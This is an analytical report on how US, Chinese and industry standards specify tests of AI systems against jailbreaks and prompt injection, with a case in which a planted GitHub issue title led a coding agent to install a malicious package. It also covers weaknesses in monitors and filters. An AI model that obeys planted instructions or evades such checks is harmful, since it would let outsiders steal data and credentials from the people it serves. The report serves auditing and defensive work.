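MS-2.7-007 answers the four questions from the first section poorly. It doesn't specify whether testers attack the bare model or the finished product. It names a type of attack but not the attacker's access, knowledge or persistence. It gives the procedure only as "red teaming" and sets no pass criterion. A vendor could spend an afternoon typing hostile instructions into its assistant's chat window and record the action as done. An auditor who expected testers to send hostile emails to a live mailbox would disagree, but the action doesn't specify which test is required.

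Combining it with GV-1.3-002 lets an auditor compare the test results with a threshold set in advance. However, the vendor chooses that threshold, as under Article 9(8) of the EU AI Act.

NIST left the numbers out because the science of AI measurement and safety is in what the Profile calls a "generally immature state", and organisations are free to tailor how they measure risk. That flexibility is sensible in advice but causes more trouble in law, and Texas has partly turned the Profile into law. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as systems intended to encourage self-harm. It does not require anyone to test safeguards, but a company accused of a violation has a defence if it discovered the problem through adversarial testing or red teaming, or through an internal review while it "substantially complies"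 with the Profile. It is hard to say what counts as substantial compliance with 200 suggestions. One expert witness might count all the actions a company carried out, while another might consider only the few relevant to the violation.

### The attack taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues wrote NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, to give people a common vocabulary, but it also collects defences. Against direct attacks by a user, it lists measures for each stage of a model's life:

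- During training, developers can make harmful capabilities harder to reach.
- Before release, they can run automated scans, hire expert red teams and pay outsiders who report weaknesses.
- Once the model is in use, operators can reword a prompt before the model reads it, run several slightly altered copies and combine the answers, limit the number of queries, or ban abusive users.

Operators can also use a second model to detect harmful exchanges and end them. Vassilev and colleagues warn that the second model can itself be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. Rewording prompts can also make the answers worse.

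Some of these measures don't carry over to indirect prompt injection. Banning a user works against a jailbreaker, but not against someone who emails instructions to an assistant, because that attacker doesn't need an account. For indirect attacks, the taxonomy's suggestions include training models to rank instructions by how trustworthy the source is, and filtering instructions out of third-party material. Designers can also split the work between models with different permissions. In an email assistant, a model with no tools could read each incoming message and pass on only the sender, the date and a topic from a fixed list to a second model, which can send mail but never sees the message itself.

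Vassilev and colleagues take a position close to David C's on both kinds of attack. Because no current defence stops every attack, they advise designers to consider building systems on the assumption that the model will sometimes do what an attacker wants.

The taxonomy lets auditors describe an attacker precisely. "Query access" means that the attacker can send prompts to the system, and "resource control" means that the attacker can alter something the system will read. An attacker may know everything about the model, including its weights (white-box), almost nothing (black-box), or something in between (gray-box). A test plan that specifies "resource control over incoming email, gray-box" answers the second of the four questions. Auditors may still disagree about whether that is the right attacker to test, but they will understand the description in the same way.

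Attacks also have codes, so an audit report can refer to indirect prompt injection as NISTAML.015. The codes are less useful for jailbreaks, which don't have their own. The index gives NISTAML.018 to "Prompt Injection", but the chapter on direct attacks uses it for every direct prompting attack, including jailbreaks. An audit report that lists a test for NISTAML.018 could therefore mean that testers asked a chatbot for weapon recipes, or that they tried to make a shop's assistant run a forbidden database query. Adding the code for the attacker's goal helps, because NISTAML.04 stands for misuse, the usual aim of a jailbreak.

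The taxonomy in AI 100-2 sets no requirements. It also doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. Two vendors could both truthfully report that they "apply the mitigations in AI 100-2" when one has added a warning to its system prompt and the other has rebuilt its product around two separate models. An auditor can therefore learn almost nothing from such a report.

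The taxonomy could not easily rank the defences either. According to Vassilev and colleagues, results from different papers are routinely impossible to compare because researchers use different assumptions and methods. They want people who propose a defence to try to break it, since many defences look powerful until someone does. They also want evaluators to measure robustness together with other qualities, such as accuracy. If one assistant resists more attacks and another gets more of its ordinary work right, the better choice depends on the use.

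This is NIST's most useful advice on evaluation, though it is aimed more at researchers than at auditors. It names public benchmarks and free testing tools such as Garak and PyRIT, but sets no target scores. It also recommends evaluating systems continuously after release. NIST (2026) has since announced a mathematical proof that it says supports continuous monitoring and updating.

The 2025 edition devotes only two paragraphs to the security of agents and describes research on the subject as early-stage. NIST's November draft of the successor, SP 2400-102, focuses on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on agentic systems, so auditors should be able to cite those attacks more precisely. The draft's stated purpose is still to inform other standards and future practice guides, so the final version won't require tests either.

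NIST has also run its own experiments in hijacking agents. In *Back to the Future*, a post on NIST's cybersecurity blog, Fisher (2026) argues for giving agents a strong identity foundation.

### Control overlays for SP 800-53

The control overlays could help auditors more than either of these documents, because there is already a system of requirements and assessments based on SP 800-53. A control is a safeguard, such as limiting access rights or logging events. NIST sorts systems into low, moderate and high impact, according to the harm a security failure could cause, and gives each level a baseline set of controls. An overlay adapts the controls to a particular situation. It can add controls to the baseline, reword them, explain how they apply, or fill in details that SP 800-53 leaves to each organisation, such as how often to scan for weaknesses.

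So far NIST has shown what an AI overlay might look like only for predictive AI, which covers systems that forecast or classify, for example by predicting when a machine will break down. The annotated outline that NIST (2026) released for a January workshop assumes that an organisation already has a security programme and has put the moderate baseline in place. Its authors then map the attacks in AI 100-2 to controls and tailor the controls to each use. The entry for least privilege, the rule that everyone and everything gets only the access it needs, has these fields:

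| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | AC-06, Least Privilege |
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Life-cycle phase | Continuous |
| Assumption | The organisation may manage access to the AI system together with access to its other systems |
| Tailoring (discussion) | Give users, services, models and pipelines the minimum access rights for their functions; consider a separate identity for each training pipeline, model-running service and monitoring agent |
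| Attack codes | NISTAML.011 (model poisoning), NISTAML.013 (data poisoning) |

The entry extends a familiar rule to models and AI agents. An auditor can check it by listing every account and what each one can do, though opinions may differ about which rights a function needs, as with ETSI's provision on permissions. Organisations need only "consider" the advice on separate identities, so an organisation that considers it and decides against it has still followed the entry.

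In ten of the outline's 11 sample controls, NIST changes only the discussion, which in SP 800-53 explains a control but adds no requirements. Most of the AI-specific material is therefore in a part that an auditor cannot enforce. The exception is RA-05, on vulnerability scanning, where NIST also fills in the blank for when to scan. Scans would take place at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses. This is firmer than ETSI's recommendation to retest after a major update, although people will argue over which changes are "significant", just as they will over which updates are "major".

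An entry on quality metrics, SA-15(01), comes closest to a pass criterion. The metrics can include benchmarks for resilience against known types of attack, and organisations are expected not to deploy a model that misses them. But as with GV-1.3-002, the organisation sets its own standard, though in a more formal setting. An overlay is well suited to improving on this, since NIST could fill in the blank with a number, as it did with the scanning dates.

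None of the sample controls refers to the codes for direct or indirect prompt injection, which is reasonable in an outline about predictive AI. Under SI-03(08), software that takes in data should check it for system commands, much as other software detects SQL injection. This passage would be a poor model for the overlays that do have to cover prompt injection. The check may work for a stream of sensor readings, where a command looks out of place, but it would work badly for email, where "please forward the contract to Anna" is a normal request. David C's warning about the SQL comparison fully applies there.

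NIST plans overlays for generative AI assistants, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists these as proposed uses but has no drafts of them. When the page was last updated, on 20 October 2026, the January outline was still the most advanced text. Under that outline, drafts of the first two volumes, an overview and the predictive overlay, were due by the end of June 2026, the third quarter of the fiscal year. The volume on agents is planned last, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

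Until then, whether a product has any overlay text to follow can depend on the type of model it uses. The predictive outline uses CV screening as one of its two examples, so a firm whose tool scores CVs with a predictive model can already consult a draft entry on access rights. If the tool uses a language model, as in David C's example of a candidate who hides instructions in a CV, the firm also needs the generative overlay, which does not exist.

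The project's title uses "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST renamed the project in October from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to COSIS. The new term still covers ordinary AI, so a program that predicts when a pump will need maintenance is now "Predictive SI". Earlier documents keep their old wording, so a contract that cites "NIST AI 100-2" still points to the right text, but anyone looking for current guidance has to search under both names.

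### The largest developers: California and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, applies only to the companies with the most advanced models and comes close to requiring them to test their safeguards. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of measures against them. This covers a jailbreak that yields a nerve agent recipe but not a leaked contract. The Act doesn't prescribe a test, so an auditor can check whether a company followed its framework but has little basis for objecting that the framework is too weak.

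The White House accord is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed it at the end of September and that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding.

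In early December the administration's AI task force set deadlines for the accord. The six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have also set a January date for board reviews.

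The commitments, as reported, cover who checks a company and who is responsible for the results, but include no test for jailbreaks or prompt injection. The January standards could add one, for example by requiring a company to attack its own safeguards before each release and show the results to its auditor. They could also stop at rules on who approves a release, which would leave the auditor with only meeting minutes to check. Even an auditor hired on the last permitted day will start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against.

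The auditors are another weak point. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services and would gain from stricter rules on who may do this work. The question is still a good one, especially for these attacks, because the result of a red-team test depends heavily on who runs it.

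## What does China's standard for generative AI services test?

Unlike the European and US documents, China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets out a test with sample sizes and a pass mark. The standard, in force since 1 November 2025, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks. It sets no pass mark for resistance to attacks, and a provider can meet its one clause on injection attacks with paperwork. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published a full English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

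### A recommended standard that companies can't easily ignore

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which has no legal force of its own. The binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued in July 2023. Under Article 17, providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if their services can shape public opinion or mobilise people. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) reports that in practice this requirement covers all public-facing AI services, including chatbots and image generators. It calls GB/T 45654 "a de facto compliance benchmark" for registering large models. One of the standard's purposes, according to its introduction, is to support filing.

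The standard covers only services offered to the public, such as a shop's chatbot, so it excludes an email assistant that a company builds for its own staff.

### The content test

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight are types of content that violate "socialist core values", such as pornography and incitement to subvert the state. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers from sensitive services, such as those providing medical information.

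The standard has no specific category for nerve agent recipes. An assessor could put one under "other content prohibited by laws" or under endangering people's health. The standard's predecessor, a technical document from February 2024, told developers to pay attention to chemical and biological weapons, but the drafters of the national standard removed that passage, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise that explains the May 2024 draft.

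For the content test, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least once a month. The bank must cover every language and type of output the service offers. Each of the 17 political and discrimination risks needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 risks needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes.

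Testers then draw at least 1,000 questions at random and have people check the answers. They draw at least 1,000 for a second check by software, which uses keywords and classification models (programs that sort text into categories). In each check, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

The standard is unusually clear about which system is tested. It defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, before any other processing, and applies the 90% requirement to that output. A filter that blocks bad answers before they reach the user therefore can't raise the score.

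The pass mark applies to all the risks together, with no minimum for any single risk. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 each on terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. A model that answered all 150 badly and everything else well would score about 92.5% and pass.

Providers must also have a procedure for repeating the assessment in-house after important updates, and assessors check for a record of each repeat. This is firmer than ETSI's recommendation to retest, but the Chinese standard does not define "important".

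### The refusal test

A second test checks whether the model refuses the right questions. It requires two more banks of at least 500 questions each, also updated monthly. One contains questions the model should refuse, covering the 17 political and discrimination risks, and the other contains questions it should answer on related subjects, such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, or gender and health.

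| What testers measure | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Where the pass mark appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% in each check | Clause 5.2 and Appendix B |
| Refusals where refusal is due | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% | Appendix B only |
| Refusals where an answer is due | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% | Appendix B only |

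The last row limits over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests. A model that refused everything would do very well on the first two measures but fail the third. None of the European or US documents sets a comparable limit, so a company could satisfy their clauses on resistance with a chatbot that is almost useless.

Where the numbers appear matters because clause 5.2 is a "shall" clause, while Appendix B is "for reference". If a model refuses 280 of the 300 questions it should refuse (about 93%), one auditor could fail it under Appendix B, while another could pass it because clause 5.2 requires refusals but sets no rate. They couldn't disagree in this way about a content score of 88%, because clause 5.2 itself sets the 90% minimum. The sizes of the question banks and samples are also only in Appendix B, so a provider might argue that 90% on a few hundred questions is enough. That argument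 is weaker because a note to clause 5.2 cites the part of Appendix B with the 1,000-question samples as the test method.

The refusal requirement is poorly worded for jailbreaks. Under clause 5.2, a model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that "obviously induce" illegal and unhealthy content, and must answer all others. Read literally, the clause requires the model to answer a question about weapons if the user disguises it well enough as a scene in a novel, although the answer must still be free of the listed risks.

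### Injection attacks and hostile input

Clause 5.3 requires providers to monitor model input continuously "to prevent malicious input attacks, such as injection attacks, data theft, and adversarial attacks". This is more explicit than any binding provision in ETSI's standard. "Model input" is broad enough to include an email or web page that an assistant reads, so the clause can cover indirect prompt injection. But the Chinese standard doesn't define "injection attacks", so a security engineer could take it to mean SQL injection.

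Under Appendix B, assessors check this clause entirely from documents. They look for a system of input monitoring, a plan for detecting malicious input, and monitoring logs or records. If all three exist, they record compliance. They send no hostile input and don't have to check whether the detection has ever caught an attack. Two auditors would probably agree on the verdict, but it would be little evidence of whether a stranger could take over the assistant with an email.

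The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security. CSET chose "safety" for most of the translation because the drafters mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. This focus helps explain why the measured tests include no attacker.

Clause 6.5 requires providers to detect illegal or unhealthy user input with keywords, classification models or other means. They must also publish a rule for suspending users who enter such content repeatedly, or more than a set number of times in a day. This could hinder someone who tries dozens of versions of a jailbreak, but each provider chooses the number, so even a daily limit of 5,000 would comply. The clause covers only what users enter, so it does not address instructions that a third party plants in a document.

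Assessors again rely on paperwork for clause 6.5. They read the technical documentation to confirm that a detection mechanism exists, check that the provider has published its suspension rule, and interview the staff who monitor the service. Appendix B sets no minimum detection rate, so a filter that catches only 20% of forbidden requests can still pass.

The keyword library must contain at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each political risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination, and the provider must update it at least weekly. An auditor can count the entries in seconds, but the count is weak evidence of protection. Users can often avoid the listed words by rephrasing, and the required categories don't include trade secrets or dangers to health.

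For models that run on a user's own phone or computer, clause 6.7 also requires checking the output, using technologies such as keyword libraries. This comes closer to requiring a content filter on outputs than anything in ETSI's standard, but assessors only check that the mechanism exists.

### Must the question banks contain jailbreaks?

The provider writes the questions, sets the criteria for recognising each risk in an answer, and usually runs the test. Providers may hire an outside agency of their choice, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost nobody had done so.

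This control over the bank can decide the result. Suppose a model answers 98% of direct questions safely, but only 70% of questions disguised as fiction or research. It scores 98% on a bank of direct questions and fails with about 89% on a bank in which a third of the questions are disguised. Both banks can follow Appendix B to the letter, and the provider that tested more seriously is the one that fails. (Chance also plays a part near the pass mark, since each sample contains different questions.)

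Readers of the earlier versions came to opposite conclusions about whether a provider has to include such disguised questions. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a comparison of government rules and company policies, reads the February 2024 predecessor as requiring red teaming, with minimum requirements for the test data. Bit Wise finds no such requirement in the draft that followed, which largely copies that predecessor. On this reading, the tests consist of simple questions and answers, and nobody has to try to trick the model. Bit Wise gives an invented example in which a chatbot refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, then describes them once the user claims to be researching foreign misinformation. A model with that weakness could still pass. (Bit Wise adds that real Chinese chatbots don't fall for anything so simple, and that services usually close a chat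 after a refusal.)

One phrase in the final text favours the stricter reading. A note to clause 5.1 defines a "safety risk test question bank" as questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs". Direct questions rarely have that effect on a well-trained model, so a bank that met this definition would need jailbreaks or something similar. But the clause is about training, and such a bank is only an example of a measure that providers may adopt. The banks used for the pass marks have different names, and Appendix B describes them by size, language, output type and risk, without mentioning disguised requests or multi-turn conversations. The standard is therefore better read as allowing jailbreak attempts but not requiring them.

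Clause 5.1 also suggests using the question bank to improve the model and then retesting, which is sensible. But the standard does not require the final test to use different questions from those used in training, so a high score may partly reflect the model having learned the provider's own questions.

### What regulators test themselves

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, published in Bit Wise, includes accounts from Chinese lawyers who guided companies through the filing process in 2024. They describe a second stage of testing, carried out by officials, in addition to the provider's own tests. The company gives the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, test accounts for the unreleased model. If the regulator is not satisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds. Some of the lawyers said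 the CAC had outsourced the testing to other organisations.

The provider also submits its keyword list and test questions, so an official can see whether the questions are all easy and ask for harder ones. This partly offsets the provider's control over the questions, but it depends on the official doing so.

The regulator doesn't publish what it tests. The lawyers agreed that content was the priority. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, which summarises reporting by the Financial Times, describes a series of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said the tests took months of trial and error. Officials may well try jailbreaks during that time, since that would be an obvious use of a test account, but none of these sources shows that they do, or how often an attack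 may succeed.

The technology company NetEase says that provincial offices often want scores higher than the standard's published pass marks, Bit Wise reports. NetEase recommends a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%. It sells compliance services, so it has an interest in recommending more work. If it is right, the same model could pass in one province and fail in another.

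Scholars disagree about whether the filing process is registration or licensing. The lawyers' accounts fit licensing better, because the regulator can keep a service offline until it is satisfied. By 31 March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies gave up or why.

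A common set of questions could reduce these differences. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities have started building a safety benchmark for AI models. If regulators used it for filing, providers would no longer choose all the questions. The concerns Chen mentions are data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), so the benchmark may not cover jailbreaks.

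### New standards for agents

GB/T 45654 tests what a model writes, so it misses most of the harm from prompt injection. If an email makes an assistant forward a contract, that might count as disclosing trade secrets, one of the standard's 31 risks. But testers only read answers to questions, so they wouldn't see the forwarding.

China is preparing a mandatory standard for agents. Yi (2026), in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, reports that the risks now come from what AI systems do as well as what they write, and include misuse of tools and loss of control over permissions. The standard will apply to agents offered to the public, and its drafters aim to set technical requirements that can be tested. The official notice of approval, the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), is dated 27 June 2026 and gives the project an 18-month schedule,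 so the standard should be ready around the end of 2027.

SESEC's *TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report by a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the planned contents include system permissions, tool calls, human intervention in high-risk operations, protection of inputs and outputs, logs and emergency shutdown. It also records objections that the definition of an agent is unclear, the technology is immature, and binding rules could come too early. The unclear definition matters most to an auditor, who has to know whether a chatbot with a single search tool counts as an agent before applying any of the clauses.

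SESEC also describes a proposed standard on how agents handle data. It would require whitelist-based access control, similar to a tool permission list, and checks whenever an agent calls a tool or writes to its long-term memory. Some high-impact operations would need approval from two people. Auditors could inspect these controls on a live system.

On 29 July 2026, TC260, the committee responsible for China's cybersecurity standards, published two draft practice guides, one on AI browsers and one on how agents interact with each other and with tools (USITO, *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines*, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. The guide on interactions recommends safeguards such as identity authentication and access control (MLex, *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard*, 2026). Because these are recommendations, the guide won't bind anyone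 by itself.

The most detailed list of attack tests comes from employees of China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms company that leads the drafting of the mandatory standard. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes 55 metrics, with separate tests for direct jailbreaks, indirect injection, attacks spread over several turns, and the "confused deputy" problem that David C describes. It is an informational draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, and it expires on 6 January 2027. The draft has no official role in the Chinese standard, but if China Mobile uses these tests in its drafting work, providers may have to show how their agents respond to actual attacks.

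## What do industry checklists and certification schemes require?

Corporate buyers often ask an AI vendor for a certificate or a completed security checklist, even where no law requires one. Some schemes certify a management system, so auditors check how a company develops and controls its AI. Others verify a product, so testers check what a particular system does.

The difference matters in cases like that of Cline, an AI coding tool that millions of developers use. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an outsider could compromise Cline's releases by filing an issue on GitHub, as *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026) recounts. A prompt injection in the issue's title made Anthropic's Claude model install a malicious package. The attacker could then steal the credentials used to publish Cline's software.

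An auditor of Cline's management system would ask whether the company had considered this risk and made someone responsible for it, while a product tester would file an issue containing a planted instruction and check what the agent installed.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. Auditors from a certification body read a company's AI policy, risk and impact assessments, internal audit reports and management review minutes. They also interview staff to check whether they work as the documents describe. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company has to justify leaving any out. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

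One of those controls requires the company to define and document how it tests its AI systems and by what criteria, but it does not mention jailbreaks or prompt injection. For example, the maker of an email assistant could decide to test it with 20 hostile emails a year and accept up to five successful attacks. If the company runs the test, records the result and reviews it as planned, it can pass the audit even if five attacks succeed. An auditor might question whether that tolerance fits the company's own risk assessment, but the standard provides no number to compare it with. A company whose assistant resists all 20 emails could still get a bad audit report if nobody kept records.

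The certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that a company takes responsibility for AI risk, but weak evidence that its controls would stop any given attack. It may not cover the product a customer is buying. Beard, in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, makes the general point that governance documents alone don't prove that controls work. Beard works for LRQA, which sells AI penetration tests, but the point follows from what the auditors examine.

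A companion document, ISO/IEC 27090, directly addresses security threats specific to AI systems throughout their life cycle, including their consequences and how to detect and mitigate them. It was still a draft in 2025, when OWASP's AI Exchange, a volunteer project on AI security, reported contributing 70 pages to it. Companies cannot be certified against ISO/IEC 27090 because it is guidance. It could still make ISO/IEC 42001 audits more consistent, because an auditor could cite it when a company's risk assessment leaves out prompt injection.

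### OWASP's testable requirements

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a checklist for testing products. Version 1.0 has 12 chapters and 191 requirements, each beginning with "Verify that". Level 1 requirements apply to every AI system, Level 2 to systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 to uses such as critical infrastructure. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems.

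The examples below come from two chapters in pre-release drafts from spring 2026, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security* and *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*.

| Subject | Draft requirement | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 9.3.3: software checks tool outputs "against strict schemas and security policies" before the agent uses them | 1 |
| Input | 11.6.1: inputs from untrusted sources "pass through anomaly detection" before they reach the model | 2 |
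| Output | 11.1.1: guardrails "prevent the model from generating disallowed content categories" | 1 |
| Output | 11.1.2: a set of tests, including jailbreaks, is "run on every model update or release" | 1 |
| Actions | 9.2.1: the system blocks privileged or irreversible actions "until an explicit human approval is received and verified" | 1 |
| Actions | 9.6.1: enforced policies "restrict which tools an agent may invoke" and with which parameters | 1 |
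| Attack testing | 11.2.4: robustness tests use adaptive attacks "to confirm no measurable robustness loss across releases" | 3 |

The requirement numbers changed between the draft and version 1.0, so an audit report has to state the version. In the draft, 9.4.3 covers tamper-evident audit logs, but in version 1.0 it requires agents' identity credentials to "rotate on a defined schedule". For this reason, OWASP recommends citing a requirement in the form v1.0-C9.4.3.

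The requirements on actions are the easiest to audit. If Cline's agent only needed to sort issues, a policy under 9.6.1 would bar it from installing packages, whatever an issue's title contained. An auditor could have the agent attempt an installation and see whether the software around the model blocks it. Auditors are more likely to disagree over 9.2.1. Nobody can unsend an email, so one auditor might call every outgoing message irreversible and demand approval for each, while another might demand it only for messages with attachments. The draft's examples of actions that need approval include "external notifications", which favours the stricter reading, but that reading would make an email assistant tedious to use.

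Approval also helps only if the person can see what they are approving. Under draft requirement 9.2.2, the system must show the complete action, including the recipient, but this applies only from Level 2. At Level 1, an employee could approve "send file to Anna" without seeing that Anna's address is outside the company.

The input requirements are weaker against prompt injection. A schema describes the format that data must have, such as a title of at most 200 characters. The hostile title in the Cline case could have satisfied such a schema, because it was a valid title. According to Beard, version 1.0 also requires screening for indirect prompt injection in responses from tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of linking models to other software. An auditor can confirm that the screening exists, but may have no agreed standard for how much it must catch.

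For jailbreaks, 11.1.2 settles when to test more firmly than ETSI's recommendation to retest after major updates. However, it requires a company to run the tests, not to pass them. Under 11.1.3, at Level 2, an automated evaluator measures how often the model produces harmful content and flags any worsening beyond a defined threshold. A model that was bad from the start would not trigger it. The same weakness affects 11.2.4, since an assistant that leaked files in 40% of attacks before an update and still leaks them in 40% afterwards has lost no robustness. (A small test also makes a loss harder to measure, so it helps the company pass.)

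Adaptive attacks also appear only at Level 3 of the draft, in requirement 11.2.4, so a company that follows OWASP's advice and aims for Level 2 could do all its testing with a fixed list of known jailbreaks.

OWASP's better-known Top 10 lists, which include separate lists for language model applications and for agents, rank risks and do not set requirements. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 list for language model applications puts prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency" (giving an AI system more power than it needs). SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* notes that relatively few prompt injection incidents have been recorded so far.

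A contract that requires "compliance with the OWASP Top 10" is therefore hard to enforce. A vendor could respond with a table listing a planned measure for each risk, or with the results of 500 attempted injections. Respan, a software vendor, contrasts the Top 10 with OWASP's older verification standard for ordinary applications, which contains controls to verify. AISVS is the equivalent for AI, so a contract would be easier to enforce if it cited individual AISVS requirements.

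### AIUC-1: regular attacks by outsiders

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also arranges insurance for the agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, the scheme assesses safeguards against prompt injection and jailbreaks, privacy, safety, reliability, and how an agent behaves on its own in a range of real-world conditions.

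AIUC-1's main clause on attacks is B001. According to LatticeFlow, an AI assurance company, it requires qualified third parties to test the system's resilience to adversarial inputs and prompt injection, using a recognised taxonomy of attacks. *Security*, an independent web guide to the scheme, describes the testing as quarterly and adds jailbreaks and data poisoning to the list of attacks. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes the same testing without mentioning a third party or a frequency. A vendor that relied on this description might plan a single in-house test and fail its audit, so companies should work from AIUC's current text.

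If auditors apply the clause as LatticeFlow and *Security* describe it, B001 is stricter than most of the official documents. ETSI only recommends independent testers, and the Chinese standard lets providers test themselves. With quarterly testing, testers should try a new type of attack within about three months of it becoming known, although an assistant that changes every week will go through a dozen versions between tests.

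B001 does not specify how hard the testers must try. *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, a sales page for readiness checks, offers an open-source package of 209 tests as a way to do the quarterly testing. One auditor might accept a run of those tests, while another might insist on people who study the agent's defences and revise their attacks.

D003, one of the clauses on controls, requires companies to restrict unsafe tool calls, and a related clause requires third parties to test tool calls. For an email assistant, that could mean blocking mail to outside addresses and hiring an outside tester to try to bypass the block. The result depends on what counts as "unsafe", since forwarding a contract to an outside address is often normal work. The auditor therefore needs the company's own list of permitted recipients before testing the block.

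*Security* also lists real-time input filtering (B005), with a confidence threshold for each risk category, and monitoring for injection patterns (B002), with rules updated every quarter. Auditors can read the thresholds and update dates from the live system. However, a threshold only determines how sure the filter must be before it blocks an input, and a filter set to block at 80% confidence may still miss most attacks.

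### The AI Controls Matrix: detailed evidence for broad controls

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix has 18 domains, from auditing to managing employees' devices. Its controls are short and general, but the Alliance also publishes advice on the evidence auditors should ask for. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) covers companies that build products on top of models, such as email assistants.

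| Control | What the company must do | Evidence the auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| A&A-02 | Have independent assessments at least once a year | Assurance reports that cover AI risks; records of red teaming or penetration tests by independent specialists |
| AIS-05 | Have a security testing strategy, with acceptance criteria for new versions | Tests that cover prompt injection and data leaks through outputs; tracked results and fixes |
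| AIS-09 | Validate, filter, modify or block hostile input "as necessary" | Documentation; a working filter; periodic red-team reports, including multilingual attacks |
| AIS-10 | Do the same for output | Output checks; metrics on unsafe outputs; red-team findings that led to improvements |
| AIS-11 | "Establish security boundaries for agents" | A list of each agent's roles, permitted actions and interfaces; technical enforcement; logs of unapproved tool use |
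| AIS-13 | Run AI tools and plugins in isolated environments | An inventory of tools; limits on network and file access; results of attempts to break out |

AIS-11 has only five words and would be as vague as any clause in the ETSI standard without its audit guidance. Under that guidance, auditors ask for a list of permitted actions and check that software enforces it, so different auditors will usually reach the same result. For AIS-13, the auditor also compares the company's inventory of tools with its product documentation, plugin directories and architecture diagrams. This could reveal a tool missing from the inventory, such as a calendar connector.

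The guidance is less helpful on filters. Auditors must "verify the effectiveness of the input validation monitoring control", but the guidance sets no detection rate, and AIS-09 measures compliance against "organisational policies and applicable laws", so the control is easier to meet for a company with a lax policy. The Alliance's documents also differ in the attacks they emphasise. The audit guidance covers manipulative language and attacks in several languages, while the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) gives SQL injection and cross-site scripting, two long-established attacks on websites, as its examples of adversarial patterns. A filter built from the implementation guidelines could therefore miss attacks that an auditor using the audit guidance would check for.

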